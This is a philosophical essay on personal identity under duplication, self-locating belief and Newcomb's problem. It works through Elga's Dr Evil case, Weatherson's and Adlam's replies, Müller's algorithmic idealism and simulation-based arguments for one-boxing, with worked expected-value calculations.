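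The twins can also affect each other's lives and may meet afterwards, but the successor who saw heads can't pay or talk to the one who saw tails.

With an isolated coin, ordinary causation explains everything you can do for your successors. If you put on a hat before you look, both of them will wear it because you put it on in their shared past, just as you can leave a note for yourself to find tomorrow. The twin's whiteboard is different because your hand isn't in its past. An isolated coin could show that one person may have two futures, but Soares's claim requires one person to have hands in two different rooms.

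### Persons as types, and one pain or two

Philosophers had considered something like the pattern reading long before Soares. In "Are Persons Bodies?" (1970), Bernard Williams imagined many copies of a woman called Mary Smith and suggested that we might then speak of a "type-person", with each copy as a token. He thought loving the type would be like loving an opera. Someone who loves *The Marriage of Figaro* will go to a poor local performance rather than hear none at all, and a lover of the type Mary Smith would settle for whichever Mary Smith was nearby. Williams expected much of what we call loving a person to break down if people could be copied in this way. Derek Parfit took up the idea in "Am I a Token or a Type?", a section of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and he too distinguished love for a type from ordinary love, which is for a particular person.

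On the pattern reading, Soares's "you" is more like two performances of the opera taken together. It isn't strictly a type-person, because types have no location.

Parfit agrees with half of Soares's claim. As Jones and Müller summarise him, he denied that we are anything over and above our brains, bodies and experiences, and he concluded that some questions like "will that person be me?" are empty. For Parfit, psychological continuity is what matters, whatever we decide to say about identity. But an empty question has no answer, and Soares answers "both".

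On the main alternative views, there are two people in the two rooms. On Lewis's view, this is because two worms pass through the rooms. There are also two people on the "stage view" of the philosopher Theodore Sider, which holds that a person is a momentary stage and that "Freya will see blue" means that a suitably connected later stage sees blue. On Sider's view, before the duplication Freya can truly say either "I will wake in the blue room" or "I will wake in the green room". She can't truly say "I will wake in both", since no later stage is in both.

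One can also count experiences instead of people. In "Quantity of Experience" (2006), Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible pain already occurs somewhere. If identical brains shared a single experience, hurting somebody here would add no pain to the world, and we would lose an obvious reason not to do it. Bostrom rejected the single-experience view because he found this consequence unacceptable, but a determined opponent could accept it.

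A defender of the pattern reading can accept Bostrom's conclusion and say that one person has two experiences. But then each room contains its own event of thinking, and "whoever is having *this* thought" seems to pick out just one of the rooms. The word "this" would work as it does on the park signs. I think Bostrom's two experiences are a bigger problem for Soares than any theory of persons, because they give "you" something to refer to on the instance reading.

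Ordinary usage may support Soares, though. In "Personal Identity and Persisting as Many" (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri tested the common assumption that our concept of a person allows someone to be in only one place at a time. In a series of studies, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. That weakens the complaint that Soares is misusing English. But it doesn't show that people would *deliberate* as though they were in two places, because judging that someone else is in two rooms is a different task from wondering which room you are in.

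### What a full description leaves out

Soares argues that the physical facts don't determine which one you are, so there is nothing to determine. Jones and Müller draw a different conclusion from nearly the same observation, which they call Restriction A. Under this restriction, there are some experiments for which a physical theory gives no joint probabilities for what all the agents will observe, even when it describes the experiment completely. In the worst case, it doesn't give probabilities even for what a single agent will observe.

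Freya is in that position before her duplication. She can know everything about the machine and still wonder whether she'll see blue or green. An outside observer can't help by repeating the experiment, because every run produces one Freya who saw blue and one who saw green, so any probability from 0 to 1 for "Freya sees blue" fits the data. If the observer instead went through the machine ten times and kept a tally, with no merging between trips, there would be 1,024 observers, one for every possible sequence of colours. They would report different frequencies, and we would have no obvious way to choose among them.

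One could add a rule to the physics, such as equal odds for each copy, which the Dr Evil case will use. Jones and Müller show that adding such a rule has a drawback. Suppose Freya and Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory, where somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine duplicates Freya but not Wigner. Everyone then wakes up, unable to tell whether there is a second Freya.

Wigner gives tails a probability of 1/2. Freya's figure can be found by considering 1,000 such laboratories, all starting with copies of the same two people. About 500 coins land heads, which makes about 1,000 Freyas in heads laboratories and 500 in tails laboratories. If Freya is equally likely to be any of these copies, she gives tails a probability of 1/3. Jones and Müller assume that telling her which laboratory she is in before the toss shouldn't change this, since all the laboratories follow the same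 procedure. So the figure is 1/3 even when there is only one laboratory. If heads leads to 99 Freyas instead of two, her probability for tails falls to 1%.

Freya and Wigner have the same information, and in a single laboratory they are talking about the same coin. But a ticket that costs 66 cents and pays $1 on heads is worth about 67 cents to her and 50 cents to him. No single probability distribution can describe what both of them should expect. Jones and Müller prove that we must give up equal odds for copies, the assumption about laboratory numbers, or the principle that you may adopt the confident prediction of someone who knows exactly what you know. I find it hard to say which is the least painful to give up.

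A follower of Parfit might reply that the trouble comes from looking for a single Freya who lasts through the experiment, when there isn't one. Jones and Müller accept this as a possible response. But Parfit also thought that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and people facing ordinary survival can surely ask what they should expect to see. The same objection applies to Soares, because it may still be sensible to ask about what comes next even if there is no fact about which copy you already are.

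### A pattern without a place

Müller has built a theory called algorithmic idealism around that question. He introduces it with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run her as a simulation. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the computer. The doctor laughs and says that there is a human being now, there will be a program later, and there are no other facts. Müller thinks she deserves an answer, and that it should be a probability.

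His first postulate is that an agent at a given moment *is* a "self state", an abstract pattern of information that includes its memories. If the universe contains many copies of this pattern, the agent should think of itself as the whole class of copies, not as a single copy that is unsure which one it is. Up to this point, Müller and Soares are very close, since both reject the idea that a person is hidden in one of several identical bodies.

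The second postulate is that if you are in state *x* now, each possible next state has an objective likelihood, and that a universal method of induction gives its value. In the simplest version, *x* is a string of bits and *y* is the string of bits that your next observations add to it. The likelihood is then proportional to

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

where M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, fed with random input, prints something that begins with *x*. Continuations that preserve the regularities in *x* do well. After a long run of ones, for example, the likelihood of more ones approaches 1. If "blue" and "green" are equally unrelated to everything in Freya's memory, they come out about equally likely, so she gets roughly even odds without anybody counting copies.

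In other cases, Müller's rule gives very different results from counting copies. Some models of the universe predict that random fluctuations will produce vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly match an ordinary brain, including its memories, though in their case the memories are false. If they greatly outnumber ordinary brains, giving each copy equal odds suggests that you are probably a Boltzmann brain and will soon see hot radiation instead of the night sky. Under Müller's rule, you are unlikely to see that radiation however many Boltzmann brains there are, because it would have nothing to do with anything in your memory. His rule also gives an answer when there are infinitely many copies, which can't all have equal odds.

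Soares keeps the ordinary physical world around the pattern, with bodies at definite places, while Müller takes the pattern to be more basic than that world. In *Information-theoretic idealism*, the slides for a talk, Müller describes himself as "an unembedded pattern" and treats the external world as emerging, to a good approximation, from the way self states follow one another. It follows from his view that shutting down a simulation doesn't in general end the lives of those inside it, but Soares's claim about the word "you" doesn't imply this.

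The theory is unfinished. In its simplest version a self state can only grow, so nobody truly forgets anything, and Müller is still looking for a version without this defect. Outsiders can't check its predictions about duplication, but Müller argues that the same rule also yields ordinary predictions that anyone can check, and that success with those is evidence for the rest. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls the theory an active research programme and not a settled solution, and its current version withdraws some of the original's stronger claims.

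Neither postulate concerns choice, so the theory doesn't determine which button the twins should press. It does apply to the labels that will appear in their rooms. Soares says only that you will become two people when the labels appear. For Müller, there is also a definite chance that you will read "Oslo" next. Anyone who has to bet on the label beforehand needs such a probability, and Soares's account of "you" doesn't provide one.

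## Dr Evil and his duplicate

Soares reasons that if no physical fact picks out one copy as you, there is no real question about which copy you are. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) describes a case in which the question still seems real even though no fact is missing. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of the world equally well, so neither can tell where he is looking from.

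A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would know more than before, even though he had already known every fact about the world. Lewis concludes that the god's new knowledge consists in correctly ascribing a property to himself, that of living on the tallest mountain. The object of this knowledge isn't a proposition, which for Lewis is a set of possible worlds, or ways for everything to be. Lewis calls such knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

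### A map without a dot

Lewis can therefore accept what Soares says about physics. Lewis compares a complete account of the world to a pocket map, which has no "you are here" dot because it is carried around. The missing dot doesn't make the map inaccurate, but someone who has the map can still be lost.

Perhaps the gods do lack an unusual kind of fact. Imagine a second possible world exactly like theirs, except that the two gods have swapped places. Some philosophers would say that a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which of these two worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if we told him which world was his, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he was on.

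This reply is a problem for Soares. If Lewis is right, no further fact about the world would answer the question, so the lack of such a fact doesn't show that the question is empty.

Lewis assumes that the gods are ignorant of something, and he says without argument that their predicament is "surely" possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher John Perry that doesn't depend on ignorance. A bear attacks a hiker called John while his companion David looks on. Both believe that a bear is attacking John, and they agree about everything else that matters, but John curls into a ball and David runs for help. To explain why they act differently, we seem to need a belief that only John has, which he would express as "it's attacking *me*".

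Some philosophers reply that this is the familiar puzzle of one thing with two names, as when somebody believes that Clark Kent is making a mess but not that Superman is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this reply may remove the need for a new theory of propositions, but beliefs about oneself would still be a distinctive category.

But the gods aren't exact copies, since they throw different things. Soares could say that the gods are two people, neither of whom knows which one he is, while exact copies are one person in two places. But the gods' world has no "this is you" mark either, so he would need a reason other than the missing mark for treating exact copies differently.

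### The message from Earth

The philosopher Adam Elga describes a case with exact copies in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies or misleads, sends him a message telling him that it has just made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his battlestation in the Force's laboratory. The duplicate is reading the same message, and its experiences are indistinguishable from Evil's. The Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and will torture it otherwise.

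Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he might ignore the threat. Elga thinks he should surrender, because he can no longer be sure he isn't the duplicate.

Elga gives no payoffs, so suppose that surrender is worth 0 to either of them. If neither surrenders, the real Evil carries out his plan and gains 10, and the duplicate loses 100. Let *q* be the probability that the reader of the message gives to being the duplicate. For that reader,

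$$E(\text{refuse}) = 10(1-q) - 100q = 10 - 110q \qquad\qquad E(\text{surrender}) = 0$$

| Who "I" am | Refuse | Surrender | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Evil on the moon, and I know it | +10 | 0 | refuse |
| One of the two, at even odds | −45 | 0 | surrender |
| Both | −90 | 0 | surrender |

On the instance reading, this needs only ordinary causation. If I am the duplicate, my refusal causes my torture, and what Dr Evil does makes no difference to me. So CDT, EDT and FDT all give refusal a value of −45, although they disagreed about the million-dollar buttons. The instance reading also allows the two to act differently. The pattern reading doesn't, because it says they make a single choice, with consequences both on the moon and in the laboratory.

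The figure of −45 is half of −90 because an instance with equal credence in being each copy expects the average of the copies' payoffs, while the pattern reading adds them up. For a fixed number of copies, the sum and the average always rank the options the same way, so the two readings can disagree about a case like this only if the credences are unequal. If Dr Evil put his chance of being the duplicate at 5%, he would value refusal at +4.5 and refuse, although the sum would still be −90.

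Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Evil could have protected himself in advance. Suppose Evil had installed a brain in a vat whose experiences also matched his own, with a machine set to torture it if it surrendered. If the torture is worth −100 to the brain and each of the three is equally likely to be the reader, refusing is worth −30 (−90 / 3) and surrendering about −33 (−100 / 3), so one brain is enough to make him refuse. The Force could respond by making a second duplicate, after which refusing would be worth −47.5 and surrendering −25. Evil could then add more brains. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race". The pattern reading doesn't prevent it, since the values with one brain are then −90 for refusing and −100 for surrendering, and refusing is still better.

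### Elga's argument for equal odds

Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr Evil, but he can't use them to show that it happened to *him*. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but the duplicate seems to remember this too, although it never happened to him. Elga compares Evil with a man called O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking by the time of the second. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't tell from this which waking it is, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

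To quantify this uncertainty, Elga uses *centred worlds*. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, representing a complete predicament someone could be in. His principle of indifference says that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart.

Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to give equal credence to being yourself and to being a deceived brain in a vat in some merely possible world, which Elga calls absurd. But the principle applies if you believe that the real world contains such brains, with experiences just like yours. Elga mentions Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man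 thinks there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one of them.

Elga's argument for the principle concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan beforehand. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which the researchers toss overnight but which has no effect on the duplication. He makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

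1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The third implies that "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads, and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, and the remaining 5% goes to "heads, and I am the duplicate". The probability that he is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

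Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, with a variation on the case. The researchers let only one of the two wake up and put the other into a coma. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes, and if it lands tails, the duplicate wakes. Whoever wakes can work out that the "either–or" in the third claim is true. Elga argues that the waker has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in exactly this state however it landed. The waker should therefore remain 10% confident of heads, and so be 90% confident of being the duplicate. If both trusted their memories, Al would wake up thinking "I made it!" and so would the duplicate, as Al could have predicted before going to sleep.

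The coma does nearly all the work. Suppose Al leans towards being the original and gives this a probability *r*, whichever way the coin landed. When he learns the "either–or", his credence in heads becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r + 0.9\,(1-r)}$$

At *r* = 0.8 this is about 31%, and it equals 10% only if *r* is one half. So once we grant Elga's first two claims, his third is equivalent to the equal split he wants to prove. Someone who leans towards thinking they are Al will accept the 31% unless there is an independent reason to think waking up is no evidence about the coin.

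### Weatherson on not knowing the odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, denies that Elga has such a reason. Al may have no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson thinks it doesn't follow that he should leave it unchanged.

Weatherson's main complaint is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk: he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks "I am the duplicate" is uncertain in the same way as the attack, and he represents such a belief by a range of probabilities, perhaps 20% to 80%. He gives "I am the original" the same range, so he treats the two alike without assigning 50% to each.

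The waker's credence in heads, by the formula above, ranges from about 3% to 31% as *r* ranges from 20% to 80%, although Al knew the night before that the chance was 10%. Weatherson defends this with an example about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about horses. At first she gives a probability of 1/6 that the die landed on two. She then hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on two only if the second horse won the race. Since she has no idea how good that horse is, she no longer has a precise probability for the die. I still think it is a weakness of this view that Al can foresee, before he falls asleep, that whoever wakes will abandon a figure he knows is correct.

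Weatherson also argues that indifference gives conflicting probabilities when there are infinitely many copies. In one of his stories, Dr Evil makes an endless series of duplicates of a woman called Morgan. All of them are immortal, but he wipes their memories every fifty years. Each copy has her number in the series, starting from 0, written in invisible ink on her left leg, and the number of wipes so far on her right. Morgan wonders how likely it is that her left number is at least as large as her right one. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers would make this true and infinitely many would make it false, so indifference gives a probability of 0. If the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers would make it false, so indifference gives a probability of 1. The same reasoning works for every number, so Morgan can argue for either probability.

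She can avoid contradicting herself by giving up the rule that if a claim has the same probability in every possible case, it has that probability overall. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than Elga's principle, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive. A similar problem arises if infinitely many copies are merely possible, even if that possibility has probability zero. It doesn't arise for Dr Evil, because he knows that there are exactly two candidates.

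By the formula for refusal, Evil should surrender if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so Weatherson's doubt matters to his choice only if *q* could be lower than that. If *q* ranges from 20% to 80%, refusal is worth between −12 and −78, and Evil surrenders without having to settle on 50%. If *q* ranges from 0 to 100%, as Weatherson also allows, refusal is worth anything from +10 to −100, and Evil needs a further rule for choosing when he is this uncertain about *q*.

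Evil could also stay certain if a person's evidence depends on what they know and not just on how things seem to them. Weatherson points out that some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold this view. If they are right, the real Evil may know that he is on the moon and be entitled to refuse, while the duplicate is equally confident but wrong. Weatherson doesn't press this against Elga, who presumably rejects such theories. The view would make the real Evil's refusal reasonable, but it would give him no way to check that he is the one entitled to refuse.

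Elga's conclusion also breaks conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, under which a certainty stays a certainty. Evil was certain who he was until he read the message. Beliefs about the time raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it isn't noon and has to stop being certain as noon approaches. It reports a general consensus that the rule needs some amendment or supplement for beliefs about who, where or when one is, so the problem isn't special to Elga.

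### Half a chance of what?

If Lewis is right about the gods, Elga's equal split doesn't need a further fact about the world. "I am on the moon" is true for one reader and false for the other, like "I am in Oslo" on the two whiteboards, so a reader can meaningfully give it a credence of 50%. That doesn't show that 50% is the correct figure, and Elga and Weatherson disagree about whether it is.

Someone who accepts the pattern reading can't say this, because for them the present "I" is in both places. But they may still want to use the figure, and they can make sense of it in a few ways.

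They could treat it as a credence about *what I will see next*. If both refuse, one will soon see the Earth explode and the other will see the torturers come in. Evil could then say that he knows who he is (both of them) but doesn't know which of these he will see. At even odds this also gives −45. But both sights will occur, and each will be seen by someone who remembers being "you". No fact about the present determines which of these viewers you will become, so the old problem is only postponed by ten minutes. Müller's theory gives a probability for the next experience, but only by adding a postulate to ordinary physics.

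The figure could instead be a *weight of concern*, meaning how much each copy's fortunes count in your decision. If *q* is the share of your concern that goes to the duplicate, the formula 10 − 110*q* stays the same, and equal concern gives −45 again. Suppose someone offers each of the two readers a ticket that pays $1 if its holder is on the moon. They must both accept or both decline, and only one ticket will pay. Someone who cares equally about the two will pay up to 50 cents per ticket, because at that price the pair spends $1 and gets $1 back. Someone who cares only about the reader on the moon will pay up to $1. An observer who saw only these prices couldn't tell whether they came from beliefs or from concern.

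Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, takes the more radical view that, for practical purposes, purely self-locating credences, such as Evil's about which of the two he is, simply encode our goals, so practical rationality can't dictate them. She also denies that we can know in advance of experience that indifference is rational, partly because of Bertrand's paradox. A "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. Treating all the possibilities equally therefore gives no definite answer until one has decided what to count.

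Evil's case can raise a similar problem. Suppose that he and the duplicate are both software, and that he runs on eleven computers in step while the duplicate runs on one. If we count two people, he has a 1/2 chance of being the duplicate, and refusal is worth −45. If we count twelve computers, the chance is 1/12, and refusal is worth about +0.8. The pattern reading doesn't settle this either, because we still have to decide whether to count Evil's gain of 10 once or eleven times.

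If Adlam is right, Evil could give up such credences and decide by what he cares about. He would surrender if he cared about both readers of the message, but he could refuse without being irrational if he cared only about the man on the moon.

But the Evil in Elga's story is selfish, so he isn't quite either of these. Lewis thought that desires can be *de se* too. A man lost in a library wants to find the exit himself. It isn't enough for him that the world is one in which some lost reader finds it, since that world may also contain a reader just like him who never gets out. Similarly, Evil wants not to be the one in pain. He has ten minutes to decide whether to surrender, and if he has no credence about whether he is the duplicate, he can't base his decision on that desire.

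## A predictor that may be running you

Dr Evil and his duplicate read their message at the same moment, but in one version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser's copy chose hours before the chooser does.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, has two boxes. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is almost always right examined you earlier. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. It can't change the contents now.

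| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the amounts you could get from the twins' two buttons, with the prediction in place of the twin's choice. As before, CDT takes the extra $1,000, however likely the closed box is to be full. Carlsmith adds that a friend who could see into the closed box would tell you to take both boxes, whatever was in it.

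Under EDT, your choice is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *R* whichever choice you make, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*R* and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*R*, so one-boxing is better when *R* exceeds 50.05%. FDT also recommends one-boxing if the predictor worked out what the agent's algorithm would return. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured two-boxing and 21% one-boxing, and most of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough.

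Here a choice seems to affect the past, whereas with the twins it seemed to act at a distance. By taking one box, you appear to put money into a box that somebody closed before you decided.

### A chooser who might be the prediction

In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson argues that anyone who could reliably predict your choice would have to be running a copy of you, because you could base that choice on anything. In his example, a chooser drifts into memories of a summer camp, counts 27 letters in a few remembered words, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Anyone who can reliably predict that choice can also predict the memories behind it. Aaronson therefore defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is also you. But then, as you stand in front of the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the flesh-and-blood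 chooser or the simulation, and pinching yourself wouldn't help because the simulation would do the same.

Andrew Critch made a similar suggestion in 2017. Lewis came close in 1979, when he wrote that the ideal way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that people described this procedure without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

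In the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a mathematics student sets out the sequence of events to show that no influence runs backwards in time. The predictor scans you and runs the simulation in a mock-up of the room. Suppose the simulation chooses at hour 0. At hour 1 the predictor fills the closed box or leaves it empty, depending on what the simulation chose, and you choose at hour 10. The simulation's choice affects the box through ordinary causation, and your choice affects nothing that happened before it.

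The simulation mustn't be able to tell that it is a simulation. Carlsmith imagines that the writing on its wall says "you're the sim". The prediction could then be wrong, because the simulation could take one box to make the predictor supply the million, and the real chooser, whose wall said otherwise, could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

So on the instance reading, you are one of the two and don't know which. Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose that both versions want the real one to be rich. If you are the simulation, one-boxing makes the real chooser $1,000,000 richer, whatever the real chooser goes on to do. If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000, whatever the simulation did. Therefore

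$$E(\text{one box}) - E(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s - 1{,}000\,(1-s) = 1{,}001{,}000\,s - 1{,}000$$

This is positive whenever *s* exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Elga's indifference principle would give even odds, at which one-boxing is better by $499,500. A causal agent can take one box for this reason without believing that anyone can affect the past.

In a comment on the student's post, Neal argues that this kind of ignorance is no threat to CDT, which can handle other cases of it. For example, you might know that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has already made a decision that their act could influence.

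The value of *s* is sometimes disputed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, runs the simulation if the coin lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. There is one chooser after heads and two after tails. If finding yourself in front of the boxes gives you no evidence about the coin, you have a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. If you give each of these three possible choosers the same probability, the chance is 1/3. One-boxing is better either way, by $249,250 at 1/4 and by about $332,667 at 1/3.

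One-boxing can be better even if your credence that you are the simulation is far below 1/1001. Suppose the predictor uses one simulation to decide what goes into the boxes of a million real copies of you. You have about one chance in a million of being the simulation, but its choice affects a million times as much money. If you want all million copies to be rich, one-boxing is better by about $999,000 in expectation.

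### Whose million?

Carlsmith doubts that the argument can save CDT in general, partly because it depends on what the simulation cares about. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so it will never spend the money. An *indexically selfish* agent cares only about what happens to "me" and counts copies as other people. For such an agent, the million drops out of the formula, which leaves −1,000(1 − *s*). Two-boxing is then better by $500 at even odds, and one-boxing is not better at any value of *s*.

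Defenders of the argument say the simulation should care about the real chooser. Aaronson builds this into the problem, while *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that its theory may fail at this point. Neal thinks it would be bizarre to have no sympathy for somebody whose thoughts are nearly identical to yours, especially when you might be that person. He also doubts that indexical selfishness is coherent. Who "I" refers to changes from minute to minute, he says, so a person who cared only about "me" would have no reason to care about their own future.

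But a selfish person could reply that they care about whoever will remember being them. The chooser at hour 10 won't remember the simulation's deliberation at hour 0, so the simulation has no future self who will collect the million. Carlsmith replies more generally that saying the simulation *should* care criticises what an agent wants, which decision theorists don't usually do. At most, the argument shows that a CDT agent takes one box if it cares about its copies.

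This matters because Carlsmith's main case against CDT, the twins with the two buttons, involves selfish agents, and CDT's advice to them was the same whether or not they knew which twin they were. Different desires would change that advice. If both twins wanted only the *original* to be rich, sending would be better by $499,500 at even odds, just as one-boxing is. If both wanted the largest total for the pair, sending would be better by $999,000, whether or not they knew which twin they were. So uncertainty about who you are helps CDT only when combined with the right desires, and some desires make it unnecessary.

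Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to twins anyway. In their example, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who reasons very much as she does and must make the same decision twice, with no memory of the first time. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *m*, Theodora stays silent each time with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{6} + 2m^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}m^3$$

Theodora would behave the same way if, for each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. That would make six simulations and one Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being Dorothea rather than a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs like these allow a causal agent to follow the policy that would have looked best in advance. The method can fail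 if Theodora's behaviour changes abruptly when Dorothea's probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount, and in some such cases no reasonable beliefs about one's location will work.

The mathematics works, but it's hard to see why Dorothea should hold these beliefs. She would have to think that she might be part of Theodora's reasoning and that this part wants a short sentence for *Dorothea*. In Carlsmith's twin case, by contrast, the only other candidate for "you" is a program that wants money for itself. His objection about selfish twins therefore holds unless we allow self-locating beliefs that are much stranger than Dr Evil's.

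### Predictors that simulate nobody

A predictor might instead go by your genes, or by how people like you have chosen. Carlsmith sees no reason why one-boxing should be right only if the predictor is running something that you might be. Commenters on Aaronson's post made a related point, that the predictor has to forecast only one choice and not your inner feelings. Aaronson replied that you could base that choice on any feeling you liked, and that he was *defining* a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. But a definition can't ensure that everything it covers has experiences. (A predictor might also model only the part of you that makes the decision.)

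Neal accepts that some predictors don't simulate anyone. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor achieves 80% accuracy by some unknown method, perhaps using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But you know you aren't a simulation, so *s* is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal agrees with CDT. He argues that if you found out exactly how your choice was connected to the predictor's data, you would take both boxes whatever the connection was, so you should take both without finding out.

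Neal recommends one-boxing only when the predictor works by simulation, which he thinks is the only way to reach an accuracy like 99.99%. Even simulation may not be that accurate for human beings, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow copying an unknown state without disturbing it. A program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy, but Neal considers that a different problem. Predictors that don't simulate anyone are therefore an objection only to someone who wants CDT to one-box every time, and Neal doesn't. Carlsmith would one-box even if the predictor were his long-dead great-grandfather, who left the boxes in the attic and was right 80% of the time, though Carlsmith feels more drawn to two-boxing in that case.

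Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate you, on the grounds that anything that will act exactly as you do should count as a copy. This would make *s* positive again. But Dr Evil was unsure who he was because his duplicate's experiences were like his own. A list of church members has no experiences, so anyone who wonders whether they are the list can be sure they aren't. If *s* is positive here, it no longer represents uncertainty about who or where you are, and it serves only to make CDT give the desired answer.

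Carlsmith's last objection is that uncertainty about whether he is a simulation isn't what persuades him to take one box. He imagines practising with Monopoly money. The closed box is full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both. He tries lunging for the second box at the last moment, hitting himself on the head and taking hallucinogens, but the predictor is always right. When he finally faces the real boxes, he expects a million from one-boxing and a thousand from two-boxing, and he doesn't think about whether he is a simulation.

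This concerns Carlsmith's reasons, but his choice could still be right for a different reason. Neal argues that if near-perfect prediction requires simulation, EDT and CDT agree in exactly the cases where one-boxing seems most attractive, so its attraction there is no evidence against CDT. Carlsmith concedes that the practice runs are more convincing when the predictor can follow his most arbitrary whims, and such a predictor is the hardest to imagine without a simulation. To separate the two explanations, we would need a predictor who is never wrong and simulates nobody. Carlsmith would then take one box and Neal's causal agent would take both, but Neal doesn't think such a predictor could exist.

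### On both sides of the closed box

On the pattern reading, you are choosing at both hour 0 and hour 10, so you don't have to wonder which. Soares's rule is that you can control what comes after any of your instances, even if it comes before another, but nothing that comes before your earliest one.

Hour 0: simulated choice → hour 1: the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty → hour 10: real choice

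| What can be affected | Before hour 0 | The box at hour 1 | The payout after hour 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the instance at hour 0 | no | yes | yes |
| By the instance at hour 10 | no | no | yes |
| By "you", if you are both | no | yes | yes |

The box is in the past of one instance and in the future of the other, and all the influence runs forwards. If the predictor had tossed a coin the day before to decide whether to invite you, the rule would put that toss out of your reach. (Whether the past can depend on a choice when it contains no copies is a separate question.)

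Soares adds that the later instance can't yet have observed what the earlier one causes. If the closed box were glass, the chooser at hour 10 would see what was in it. Unless the simulation had seen the same thing, the two would no longer be exact copies.

The next table gives CDT's advice on each reading, with the advantage in dollars.

| Who "I" am | Both versions want the real one to be rich | Each version wants money only for itself |
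|---|---|---|
| The real chooser, and I know it | take both, by $1,000 | take both, by $1,000 |
| One of the two, at even odds | take one, by $499,500 | take both, by $500 |
| Both | take one, by $999,000 | take one, by $999,000 |

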